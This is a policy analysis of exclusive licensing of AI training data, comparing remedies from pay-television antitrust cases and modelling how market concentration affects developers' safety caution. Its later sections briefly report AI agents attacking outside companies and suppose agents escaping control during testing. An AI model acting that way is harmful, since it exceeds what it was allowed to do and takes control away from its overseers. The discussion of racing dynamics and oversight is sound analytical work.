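Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google is the dominant buyer of publishers' content because it is the dominant search engine, and that it uses this monopsony power to take content for AI without paying. They also argue that Google ties together two separate things, a place in its search index and permission to use the content for AI. The AI then competes with the publishers for readers, they say, citing a Pew study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and about 15%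 without one.

Suppose Google's search engine sends a publisher readers worth $10 million a year. Google's AI summaries cost the publisher $2 million in lost visits, and a developer without a search engine would have to pay $3 million to use the same pages. If the publisher could refuse only the AI use, it would refuse or ask for payment. If refusing also means leaving the search index, the publisher would lose the $10 million, so it accepts. Google then uses the pages for free while its competitors pay $3 million, and the publisher can still sell to all of them.

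This is closer to a preferential licence than an exclusive one. It raises rivals' costs only if they pay, and many developers have trained on web pages without paying.

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, and the education company Chegg have sued Google over its AI summaries. One of their theories is "reciprocal dealing", in which a company makes customers give it something in return for its service, as CJR explains. Google calls its conduct a lawful refusal to deal on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *Penske Media Corporation et al v. Google LLC et al*. On this view, publishers have no right to set the conditions on which they appear in search results.

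Mehta has already dismissed a similar suit by the owners of small newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi. In March 2026 he held that they lacked standing and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news (Law360, *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools*, 2026). He also found that they hadn't shown that Google's search engine and its AI features were separate products, which a tying claim requires (Mealey's, *Judge Dismisses Publishers' AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google*, 2026). The ruling doesn't fully resolve Singh and Scott Morton's argument, since they define the tie as one between indexing a page and using it for AI, but it shows how easily a tying claim can fail over the definition of a product.

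The European Commission opened an investigation into Google in December 2025. According to *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, the investigation covers whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, and whether it has privileged access to content that rival developers can't get on comparable terms. The second concern would apply equally to an exclusive licence held by a dominant company.

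Britain went further in June 2026, when the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI summaries and out of the training and fine-tuning of its models. This removes the tie there, though publishers that opt out may lose readers. ICLE cites research suggesting that sites blocking AI crawlers become less visible in AI-generated results.

ICLE opposes using competition law this way. It argues that courts should first decide whether copyright law requires AI developers to pay publishers. A startup's chatbot could take just as many readers from a newspaper, yet antitrust law would not apply because the startup has no market power. ICLE also says that Google may generally choose which publishers to pay, and that selective contracts don't in themselves break antitrust law.

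But ICLE accepts that competition law should protect rival AI companies. It worries that Google's search engine gives Google's AI a route to users that other companies lack. If a dominant developer used exclusive licences to weaken its rivals, it would harm the companies that ICLE wants the law to protect. ICLE's objection is therefore much stronger against publishers' claims for payment than it would be against a claim by Developer B.

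### What competition authorities have said

France's competition authority has addressed exclusive data deals most directly. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, it warned that developers might break competition law by buying exclusive access to content creators' data, or by paying prices their competitors couldn't match. The second warning goes further than most antitrust doctrine, because outbidding a competitor is normally lawful.

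Stucke and Ezrachi quote the US Federal Trade Commission's warning that companies controlling essential inputs might use them to distort competition in generative AI. The G7 countries have also said that a lack of access to key inputs could reduce innovation and harm consumers. Neither statement specifies how much data a company would have to control to have these effects.

Authorities have done little to act on these warnings. Zheng concludes that the EU, the United States and China have all investigated AI companies cautiously because they consider the technology strategically important. None appears to have challenged an exclusive licence for AI training data, although China ordered Tencent to give up its exclusive music licences.

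The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on designated "gatekeepers" without requiring proof of harm in each case. Constantin reports that the Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but the Commission has never designated one. In April 2026, the Commission said it saw no need to amend the law for AI. ICLE notes that a standalone AI app falls outside the listed categories, so a company such as OpenAI could avoid these duties however large its chatbot became. Ordinary competition law would still govern an exclusive archive licence.

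### Whether a court could act in time

A five-year licence might expire before a court could stop it. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020. Judge Mehta ruled almost four years later and imposed remedies in September 2025. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Developer B sued on the day the licence began and its case moved at the same pace, it would win a ruling with about 14 months of the licence left and a remedy with about six weeks left, and the appeal would be heard after the licence had expired.

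By then, Developer A might have used the archive to train several generations of models. Slawson warns that companies with exclusive deals could gain a lead in quality that no court can undo. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that keeping a market open to competition is much easier than reopening it later. Undoing a lead would probably take more than ending a contract, and American courts have been reluctant to order drastic remedies. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that by September 2026, federal agencies had lost all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies.

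However, the search case is a poor guide to how long a dispute over one licence would take, because it covered more than a decade of conduct and many contracts, while Developer B would be challenging a single clause. Courts can also act before a trial, as they did in PeopleBrowsr's case. In July 2026, France's competition authority ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith with publishers while its investigation continued, according to ICLE.

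To get a temporary order from an American court, Developer B would have to show that it was likely to win and that money couldn't make up for its loss later. Its chance of winning would again depend on how the market is defined. If B couldn't show that the archive lacks substitutes, its claim would fail even if the court ruled quickly.

The threat of a lawsuit may still affect what companies sign. A successful private plaintiff in the United States can recover three times its losses, so a dominant developer's lawyers might advise it to ask for one year of exclusivity instead of five. The threat would have less effect on a developer with a small market share, or on a contract that competitors never hear about.

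## Remedies used for television rights and proposed for training data

Antitrust cases are slow, so governments have also written rules in advance for exclusive television rights. These rules gave the leading company's rivals access to important channels, but they rarely ended its lead, and British football fans paid more as a result. García and Peukert propose statutory licences for training data, which the law would make available to every developer at a rate fixed by a public body.

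### A ban on exclusive contracts

In 1992, more than 95% of American households with multichannel television got it from cable companies, which had ties to over half of the national cable channels. A satellite company couldn't attract many customers without those channels. Congress therefore told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to ban exclusive contracts between cable operators and channels affiliated with cable companies, unless the FCC found that a contract served the public interest. The *Pay TV statement* (2010) from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, credits the American rules with enabling satellite and internet-based television services to enter the market.

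The ban covered only channels that reached cable operators by satellite. A cable company could send a local sports channel over land lines and keep it from satellite rivals, as Comcast did in Philadelphia. The FCC extended its rules to such channels in January 2010, according to *FCC Closes "Terrestrial Loophole" in Cable Program Access Rules* (Scott and Glist, 2010).

Congress had set the ban to expire after ten years unless the FCC found it still necessary. The FCC renewed it in 2002 and 2007, then let it lapse in October 2012. The FCC's *Program Access Rules* (2012) explains that cable companies had become less dominant nationally, though not in every city, and that some exclusive contracts could encourage investment in new local programmes. The FCC admitted that it had little direct evidence of what would happen without the ban, because the ban had been in force for 20 years.

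Rivals can still complain about a particular contract, and the FCC set itself a six-month deadline to rule on complaints that a channel is being withheld. If the contract covers a regional sports channel affiliated with a cable company, the FCC presumes it is unfair, and the company has to prove otherwise. A ruling within six months would help a developer challenging a five-year data licence far more than a lawsuit that took as long as the Google search case.

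A copy of the 1992 ban would apply to developers that own their data sources, such as xAI with X's posts and Google with YouTube's videos. It would not affect an exclusive licence from an independent newspaper. Similarly, the original ban did not stop the National Football League, which no cable company owned, from selling its Sunday Ticket package exclusively to the satellite company DirecTV.

### An order to supply rivals at a regulated price

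Ofcom began investigating Sky (formerly BSkyB) in 2007 after complaints from BT, Virgin Media and two smaller companies. It concluded that Sky was keeping its sports channels from new rivals even though selling to them would have brought an immediate profit. Ofcom thought Sky wanted to protect its satellite business and avoid stronger competition for sports rights. In March 2010, it ordered Sky to offer Sky Sports 1 and 2 to companies on other platforms.

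Ofcom set the wholesale price by working backwards from what Sky charged viewers. Suppose Sky sells a channel for £20 a month and spends £6 per customer on marketing, billing and support. At a wholesale price of £14, a rival with Sky's costs could match Sky's retail price. A smaller rival spreads its fixed costs over fewer customers and might spend £8 on each, so it could pay only £12. Ofcom allowed for this difference in scale. Its price for each channel on its own was 23.4% below what cable companies had been paying, and its price for the two together was 10.5% below. The wholesale price matters because, in the economic models of pay television, a high fee per subscriber raises prices for everyone.

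Sky appealed, and a tribunal limited the order to certain platforms while the case continued. In August 2012, the tribunal found that Ofcom had misread the negotiations and that Sky had been willing to sell. The Court of Appeal sent the question of price back to the tribunal in 2014. BT's main internet television service did not get the channels until that November, more than four years after the original order.

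Ofcom removed the order a year later. Its *Review of the pay TV wholesale must-offer obligation* (2015) found that Sky was supplying its other main competitors under ordinary commercial contracts, so only that BT service still relied on the order. Some companies argued that Sky might have refused to supply them without the threat of regulation. Sky still had about half of the retail market and more than 70% of revenue from the most important sports channels. BT challenged the removal, but the tribunal upheld it in December 2016 (Out-Law News, 2016).

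The equivalent for training data would be an order requiring a dominant developer to sublicense its exclusive archives to rivals. The regulator would need a different method from Ofcom's to set the price, because no developer charges its users separately for what a model learned from a newspaper.

### A limit on what one buyer can hold

The European Commission objected to BSkyB's hold on live Premier League football, and in 2006 the league promised to end it from the 2007/08 season. The FA Premier League's *Commitments of the FAPL* divided 138 matches a season into six packages and barred any one buyer from winning all six. Companies had to bid for each package separately, and the league had to ignore any extra money offered for winning several. Such an offer could have let BSkyB outbid a company that could afford only one package. An independent trustee watched the league open the bids.

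A rival to Sky entered the market but soon failed. Setanta, an Irish broadcaster, paid £392 million for three seasons of matches. Advanced Television's *ESPN scores as Setanta stumbles* reports that Setanta had 1.2 million direct subscribers and needed nearly 1.9 million to break even. It lost the rights and closed its British service in June 2009. ESPN took over its matches, while Sky won five of the six packages for 2010 to 2013, the most the rule allowed.

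BT proved a stronger competitor. In 2012 it paid £738 million for two packages, according to Geey's *Initial thoughts on the 2013/14 domestic Premier League broadcasting deal*. Three years later, Sky and BT paid £5.1 billion for the next set of rights, 70% more than in the previous auction.

Butler and Massey (2018), in *Has competition in the market for subscription sports broadcasting benefitted consumers?*, found that the total cost of watching and the price per match were both higher with competing broadcasters than under Sky's monopoly. Each match was still exclusive to one broadcaster, so a fan who wanted to see them all had to pay two companies. The comparison can't show what Sky would have charged if it had kept its monopoly.

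A similar limit for data could forbid any developer from holding exclusive licences to more than half of the archives of one kind. In the earlier example of 20 archives, this would stop the leader from signing 15 owners and leaving only five archives for a newcomer that needs six. But two large developers could still take ten each and leave the newcomer with none. The limit would therefore have to apply to all developers' exclusive licences combined, or some archives would have to be reserved for non-exclusive licensing.

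### Shorter contracts

In 2003, the European Commission let News Corp combine Italy's two satellite pay television companies, Telepiù and Stream, into Sky Italia. The new company would have a near-monopoly, so the Commission limited its future exclusive contracts to two years with football clubs and three with film studios. Some existing film contracts ran for ten years. The new contracts could be exclusive only for satellite broadcasts, and Sky Italia had to offer its most valuable content to companies on other platforms.

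Some companies had instead suggested letting studios cancel their contracts at any time. The European Commission rejected this because a studio might find it easier to stay with Sky Italia than to negotiate dozens of terms with someone new. A newcomer also needs many films at once and can't plan its launch without knowing when they will become available. Fixed expiry dates, preferably close together, would let it bid for enough films to start a service.

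The same applies to a newcomer that needs six archives. If 20 exclusive licences expire in the same month, it can bid for six at once, but if only two expire each year, it needs at least three years to collect six, even if it wins every one. Lawmakers who limit the length of data licences should therefore also consider when the licences end.

Sky Italia's main rival, Mediaset, launched a pay service in 2005 on digital terrestrial television, which viewers receive through an ordinary aerial. But the European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.2876* (2010) puts Sky Italia's share of the 2009 pay television market at 85.8% and Mediaset's at 10.7%. Shorter contracts may have helped Mediaset less than another condition, which barred Sky Italia from running pay television on the terrestrial network.

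Limits on contract length may work better for newspaper archives than for football rights. A broadcaster that has to wait two years for the rights can't earn much from the matches it missed, but most of a newspaper's archive is just as useful for pretraining two years later. Limits would help less when a developer needs today's news for a chatbot. In the Google search case, Judge Mehta limited default contracts to one year.

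### An offer of arbitration

When AT&T agreed to buy Time Warner, it already owned the TV distributor DirecTV. Time Warner's Turner division owned popular channels such as CNN and TNT. The Justice Department sued in November 2017, arguing that the merged company could charge other distributors more by threatening to withdraw these channels. According to the U.S. District Court's opinion (2018), the government also argued that a blackout would drive those distributors' customers to DirecTV.

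A week after the suit began, Turner offered about 1,000 distributors "baseball style" arbitration for seven years, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2019). In this method, each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Turner also promised to keep its channels on the air during arbitration.

Suppose a developer owns an archive and asks a rival for $12 million, while the rival offers $7 million. If the arbitrator thinks $9 million is fair, the rival wins because its offer is closer. The owner would have won by asking for $10 million, so both sides have a reason to name moderate prices.

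The trial judge allowed the merger, and an appeals court upheld his decision in February 2019. The appeals court said Turner's offer made the government's objections to the judge's economic analysis "largely irrelevant" for seven years, according to Courthouse News. But the offer didn't cover HBO, another Time Warner business. Dish, DirecTV's satellite rival, lost HBO in November 2018 after the companies failed to agree on terms. An arbitration promise for training data would need to cover new collections and live feeds, as well as the archives listed when the promise is made.

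If a frontier developer wanted to buy a large forum or publisher, a competition authority could ask it to promise, as a condition of the deal, to license the data to rivals and let an arbitrator settle price disputes. The FCC imposed a similar condition in 2011, when Comcast took control of NBC Universal. But an arbitrator needs comparable prices, and most data contracts are secret. News Corp would be one of the easier cases, because OpenAI and Meta both reportedly pay it about $50 million a year.

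### García's licence as a penalty for exclusivity

García wants Congress to let data owners sign exclusive licences for only a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could license the same material on terms set by law, and the owner couldn't refuse. A body such as the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets rates for some uses of music in the United States, would set the price.

The board would deliberately set a rate somewhat worse than the owner could get by bargaining. Economists call this a penalty default, a rule that people negotiate to avoid. Only exclusive dealing triggers the licence, so an owner can avoid the low rate by selling to several developers from the start.

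Suppose five developers would each pay $10 million a year for an archive over the next five years. Developer A wants exclusive access for the first six months. The board's rate is $6 million a year, and all five developers take a licence once that period ends.

| What the owner does | Income apart from A's exclusive fee | Lowest fee the owner would accept from A |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses all five from the start | $250 million | No exclusive sale |
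| Sells to A for six months, then licenses all five at the ordinary price | $225 million | $25 million |
| Sells to A for six months, then must license all five at the statutory rate | $135 million | $115 million |

The penalty raises the price of six months' exclusivity from $25 million to $115 million. A will rarely find that worth paying, so the owner licenses everyone at the ordinary price. If the scheme works as García intends, developers will hardly ever use the statutory licence.

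The result depends on the rate. At $10 million or more, the owner would lose nothing by triggering the licence, and exclusivity would cost A no more than it does now. At $1 million, exclusivity would be prohibitively expensive, and a cautious owner might avoid even a harmless preferential deal in case the board counted it as exclusive.

The law would also have to define exclusive dealing. The New York Times has licensed its articles to Amazon while suing OpenAI, and the deal has no publicly known exclusivity clause. If the deal counted as exclusive, the newspaper could have to license its articles to the company it is suing. If it didn't, other content owners could avoid the law by leaving out the clause and refusing to license to anyone else. X's ban on training with its posts might also fall outside the law, since X isn't licensing them exclusively to an outside company.

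For private archives, García's licence would also need to make owners deliver their data, because permission would be little use without the files. American law lets a singer record a cover version of a published song without the songwriter's consent, but it doesn't make the songwriter supply the sheet music.

It also wouldn't do much about the high prices that worry her. News Corp sells to several developers, so its contracts wouldn't trigger the licence, and a startup would still have to negotiate a price with News Corp.

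### A blanket licence for everyone

Peukert's proposal doesn't depend on anyone signing an exclusive contract. Developers would pay a regulated fee for permission to train on all copyrighted material on the web. A public authority or collecting society would run the scheme, and a rate-setting body would review the fee periodically. Larger developers would pay more, and existing collecting societies would pass the money on to large and small creators. (Peukert discloses that two such societies, VG WORT and GEMA, represent him as a rights holder.)

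Exclusive permission to train on a public website would then be worthless, because every developer would already have permission. But an owner could still sell exclusive access by putting its archive behind a paywall and supplying the files to only one developer, unless the law also required it to supply the others.

Peukert wants the rate-setting body to consider how much each kind of data improves models. In the Norwegian experiments, newspapers raised the model's scores and fiction lowered them, so a body that relied on those results would pay novelists nothing, although fiction might raise scores on tests of prose quality. Dividing the money equally instead would face Sag's objection that the shares could be too small to be worth sending.

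A percentage of sales would be easier to calculate. At 1%, a developer with sales of $20 billion would pay $200 million, and a startup with sales of $5 million would pay $50,000. That is much fairer to the startup than a flat fee, though the startup might currently pay nothing. Jing's warning about collective licensing applies here too, because a collecting society could afford to pursue small developers that individual owners would ignore.

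### Statutory licences or owners' consent

A European Parliament study also recommends statutory licensing, with a regulator setting the royalties. According to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), the study warns that voluntary deals leave gaps in training data and make the data less representative. It also finds that creators tend to produce less when they discover that developers have used their work without paying. Peukert has testified to the Parliament as an expert, so the study may not be fully independent support for his proposal.

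A House of Lords committee in Britain recommended that the government rule out any new copyright exception for AI training, and strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement instead. The recommendation isn't binding. If adopted, it would let an author refuse consent for any developer to use her novels, a choice that a compulsory blanket licence would take away.

An owner who can refuse to license its work can also choose to license only one developer, so the Lords' approach would leave exclusive licences lawful, though its transparency rules might make them easier to find. García's scheme is a compromise, because owners keep the right to refuse as long as they license nobody. It protects individual writers less well, since a publisher's exclusive deal could open their work to every developer.

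The Brookings article favours a statutory licence that publishers can opt out of to make their own deals. This would preserve consent, but the owners with the most to gain from an exclusive sale would be the most likely to opt out. The licence could then cover the web in general but leave out the specialist archives that rivals would find hardest to replace. Applying García's six-month limit to owners that opt out would close part of this gap.

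### Existing limits on public-sector data

The EU's 2019 Open Data Directive already generally forbids public bodies from giving one company sole rights to reuse their documents. A public body can make an exception if a service in the public interest requires it, but must review the reasons at least every three years. It must also publish new exclusive agreements at least two months before they take effect. The same notice requirement applies to agreements that don't formally exclude other companies but are likely to restrict their use of the documents, which covers some of the contracts that worry Peukert.

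The directive is more generous to companies that digitise cultural collections. Because scanning old books and newspapers is expensive, these companies can usually have exclusive rights for up to ten years, but they must give the library a free copy of the scans.

The 2022 Data Governance Act covers more sensitive public data, such as confidential business records and personal data. It allows exclusive use only where a product or service in the general interest would otherwise be impossible, and for no more than 12 months.

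In most cases, these laws would stop a European weather service or statistics office from selling its data to only one AI developer. They don't cover private publishers, forums or makers of training tasks. They usually wouldn't cover a national library's modern newspapers either, because the directive excludes documents in which someone else owns the copyright, and the relevant part of the Data Governance Act excludes cultural institutions.

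Public bodies collect most of these data for their own work and have already paid for them with taxes, so a ban on exclusivity does little to discourage collection. That reasoning doesn't apply to a private company that needs to recover its costs.

### Investment in new data

Abbott and Marar argue that making companies share data would discourage them from building and improving the platforms that produce it. They prefer to rely on antitrust cases after any harm occurs. Their objection is strongest against an order to hand over the data at a very low price. García's licence is less likely to discourage such investment, because an owner that sells to several developers can charge whatever they will pay.

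The objection is also weak for old archives, which already exist whatever their price. It matters more for new reporting and scientific databases. Suppose a company can build a database for $30 million and expects to sell it to four developers for $10 million each. If a compulsory licence cut the price to $6 million each, the company would earn only $24 million and wouldn't build the database. A rate-setting body would have to allow for the cost of producing new material, including the cost of projects that fail.

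### Training in other countries

A developer might avoid paying for a national licence by training abroad. If Britain charged for a blanket licence but Japan still allowed most training for free, a company could train in Japan and sell the model in Britain. An archive's owner could also try to avoid a US limit on exclusive deals by giving one developer sole rights to train in Ireland and licensing nobody in the United States. American rivals would then be left without the archive unless the US law counted the Irish contract as exclusive.

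Lawmakers could apply the rules to every model sold in their country, wherever its developer trained it. But they would need to know what data each model was trained on, and other governments might object. International copyright treaties are another obstacle because they allow exceptions only in special cases that don't conflict with a work's normal exploitation. Copyright owners would argue that normal exploitation now includes selling training licences.

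### Training tasks made to order

RL environments are the data most likely to be sold exclusively and among the hardest to cover with a statutory licence. A developer often orders tasks to fix a particular weakness in its model. If rivals could license those tasks six months later, they would learn what the developer had been working on. The developer could avoid the statutory licence by hiring the programmers itself or buying the copyright outright, because the law would apply only to exclusive licences.

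A six-month wait could also make the licence useless. If models master a set of tasks within that time, rivals would gain access only after the tasks had stopped being much use for training. But with a shorter wait, developers would pay less for exclusive use, and startups would have less money to spend on removing bugs and loopholes.

Rivals can usually commission similar tasks themselves. The case for compulsory access is stronger when a training environment depends on something they can't rebuild, such as Salesforce's knowledge of its own software. Even then, an order to supply that software or information on fair terms might work better than a compulsory licence for every finished task.

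## Effects of a more concentrated market on safety norms

The remedies for exclusive licences aim to keep more developers in the market, but having more developers wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. A developer with fewer rivals can spend longer testing a model without losing customers, but it may also have less reason to test carefully, because dissatisfied customers and staff have fewer places to go.

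Studies of data licences have measured prices, contract terms and models' test scores, but not how carefully developers checked their models for danger. Any link between exclusive data and safety practice is therefore inferred from other evidence.

### A model of racing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the argument that competitors race less when there are fewer of them. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

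Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures its "enmity" towards the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of caution that is best for it, given what the others do.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.5 ahead of the runner-up, and e is 1. If the leader chose caution of 0.8, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.3. That would give it almost a 30% chance of success, which is better than the zero it gets if the leader wins. To prevent this, the leader reduces its caution to 0.5. The runner-up could now win only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster, so it stops trying. In general, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum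 of 1.

If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, they all choose a caution level of µ/(en), again capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. Each team is less cautious when there are more teams, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from making its own AI riskier. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the greatest risks.

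The table applies the formulas with µ = 4 and e = 1. The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the right values.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster with five teams | With four teams | With two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| Everyone's capability | 45% | 39% | 23% |

Going from five teams to four reduces the risk in every row, but knowing more about rivals increases it. Frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row, because they release models often and can compare them on public tests. With five teams in that row, halving enmity (e) reduces the risk from 45% to 27%, a larger reduction than losing a team brings.

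More teams can also make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, a disaster usually requires a weak team to win, which becomes less likely as more teams compete. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still favour merging teams in most situations.

In the model, teams race to a single finish line, and caution only slows them down. Real developers release one AI system after another, can learn from small accidents, and may lose customers if their systems are unsafe.

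### The number of developers and the gap between them

When capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends only on how close the runner-up is. Extra teams matter because they make a close runner-up more likely. An exclusive licence could therefore affect safety even if no team left the market. In the example with a lead of 0.5, a licence that increased the lead to 0.7 would raise the leader's caution to 0.7. If the runner-up bought the data instead and narrowed the gap to 0.3, the leader's caution would fall to 0.3.

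Richer developers can often bid more for data, which suggests that exclusive licensing would usually widen their lead. But exclusive games and series helped Xbox and Hulu more than they helped the market leaders, and a similar pattern in AI would narrow the lead.

In March 2026, White House economic official Ryan Baasch said the country was blessed to have at least five frontier labs that overtook each other every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). This competition is good for customers who want better models, but in the racing model it is close to the worst case for safety, because a leader with a tiny lead can't be very cautious without risking that lead.

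Exclusive licensing could also start a race for data, because a developer that fears losing a dataset to a rival has a reason to license it first. If the license lasts a year, the developer then has a reason to train on the data and release a model before the year ends, and it could save time by shortening safety tests.

The race could be most intense before the market becomes concentrated. Vipra and Korinek think the frontier tends towards natural monopoly. If developers expect exclusive data to help one of them take the whole market, coming second becomes worse, which has the same effect as a higher e. If exclusivity removed one of five teams but raised e from 0.5 to 1, the risk would rise from 27% to 39% in the version with public capabilities.

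*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) argues that the hope of winning the whole market already gives frontier companies an incentive to test too little and under-report risks. This incentive is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much testing companies skip.

### Competition as a discipline on safety

Competition can also raise safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

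Safety researchers and customers can put pressure on a developer by threatening to leave, but only if they have alternatives. If there were only one frontier developer, a researcher who quit over its methods would have to leave frontier work, and a customer who left over safety concerns would have to accept a weaker model. Going from five developers to four would take away much less choice than going from two to one.

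In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to the access an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). By November, Anthropic had begun working with these evaluators.

Altman's promise fits Amodei's account, but OpenAI had other reasons to make it: its agents had recently attacked outside companies, and the public was worried. Amodei also has an interest in the theory, since it justifies building frontier models at a company founded to make them safer. He acknowledges one of its drawbacks, that the lead that gives a company more influence over others also speeds up the whole field.

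The racing model can represent this discipline if we assume that careful developers attract enough customers and recruits to recover half the ground they lose through caution. With five teams, public capabilities and e = 1, this lowers the risk from 45% to 27%. If one team left and careful developers still recovered half, the risk would fall further, to 22%. But if they recovered only a third because customers and recruits had fewer alternatives, the risk would be 28%, slightly higher than with five teams. Whether concentration lowers the risk therefore depends on how much customers' and employees' choices now influence developers, which nobody has measured.

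Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer said competition reduces risk but also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. The two positions are compatible because customers can reward only the safety practices they can observe, so regulation may be needed for the others.

### When many people depend on a few models

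A fault in one model affects more people when fewer models are in use. If one of five equal-sized developers gets an exclusive license and grows from 20% to 40% of users, a fault in its model affects twice as many people. A market with fewer models may also have fewer faults, so the average number of people affected needn't rise. The greater danger is that a fault disrupts all the hospitals or banks relying on the same model at once, and they have no good substitute.

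Quirke and colleagues want software that sends each request to the most suitable of thousands of models, with other models judging the results. Several of them work for Martian, which develops such software. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as more independent voters take part, provided each is right more often than not. For example, if three models each answer 5% of questions wrongly and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong 0.7% of the time. If all three are copies of one model, the majority will be wrong 5% of the time.

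Frontier models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers train on many of the same web pages. Exclusive licences might make training data, and perhaps models' errors, differ more between developers, but any such benefit would disappear if the licences drove some developers out of the market.

The risk of some accidents depends more on the number of developers than on the number of users. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, perhaps because its agents escape control during testing. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6% with five developers and 7.8% with four. Concentration would reduce this risk even if the remaining developers were no more careful.

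### The leading developers' plan to slow down

Developers could also race less by agreeing to slow down, without any of them leaving the market. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories.

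AI developers face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer a slower race, but any one that slowed alone could lose its position. Lawfare quotes a leading developer's statement that it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies admit outside evaluators, and that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought another year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

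Competitors who agree to delay better products may be restricting output, which US antitrust law generally forbids. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate or issue waivers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Yildirim reports that Lehane didn't expect to need a waiver.

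On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. They don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent.

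The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Each company may decide on its own to slow down after hearing the others' plans, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace. But a case built on public statements could discourage developers from publicly matching each other's safety commitments, which is how Amodei's "Race to the Top" is supposed to work.

AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Hanley and Rao (2026),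 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also consider the request a ruse.

Gomez has an interest too, because larger competitors could end up writing the rules for his company, but the suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In the racing model, a company with a secure lead takes more care, but in an ordinary market it can also charge more and improve its products less.

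Exclusive data licences would make this conflict sharper. Developers taking part in a slowdown would worry that outsiders might use the time to catch up. If the participants held sole rights to scarce data, catching up would be harder and the slowdown easier to maintain, but the slowdown would also fit Ferguson's description more closely. Regulators could require participants to give up exclusive licences in return for antitrust protection, but they would then need another way to stop outsiders from racing ahead.

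A smaller group of developers can reach an agreement more easily. Going from five developers to three reduces the number of pairs that must trust each other from ten to three. A smaller group could also find it easier to fix prices or agree to spend less on safety, so outside evaluators would have to check how the developers used the extra time an agreement gave them.

Some joint safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully excuse harm to competition because of a safety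 benefit.

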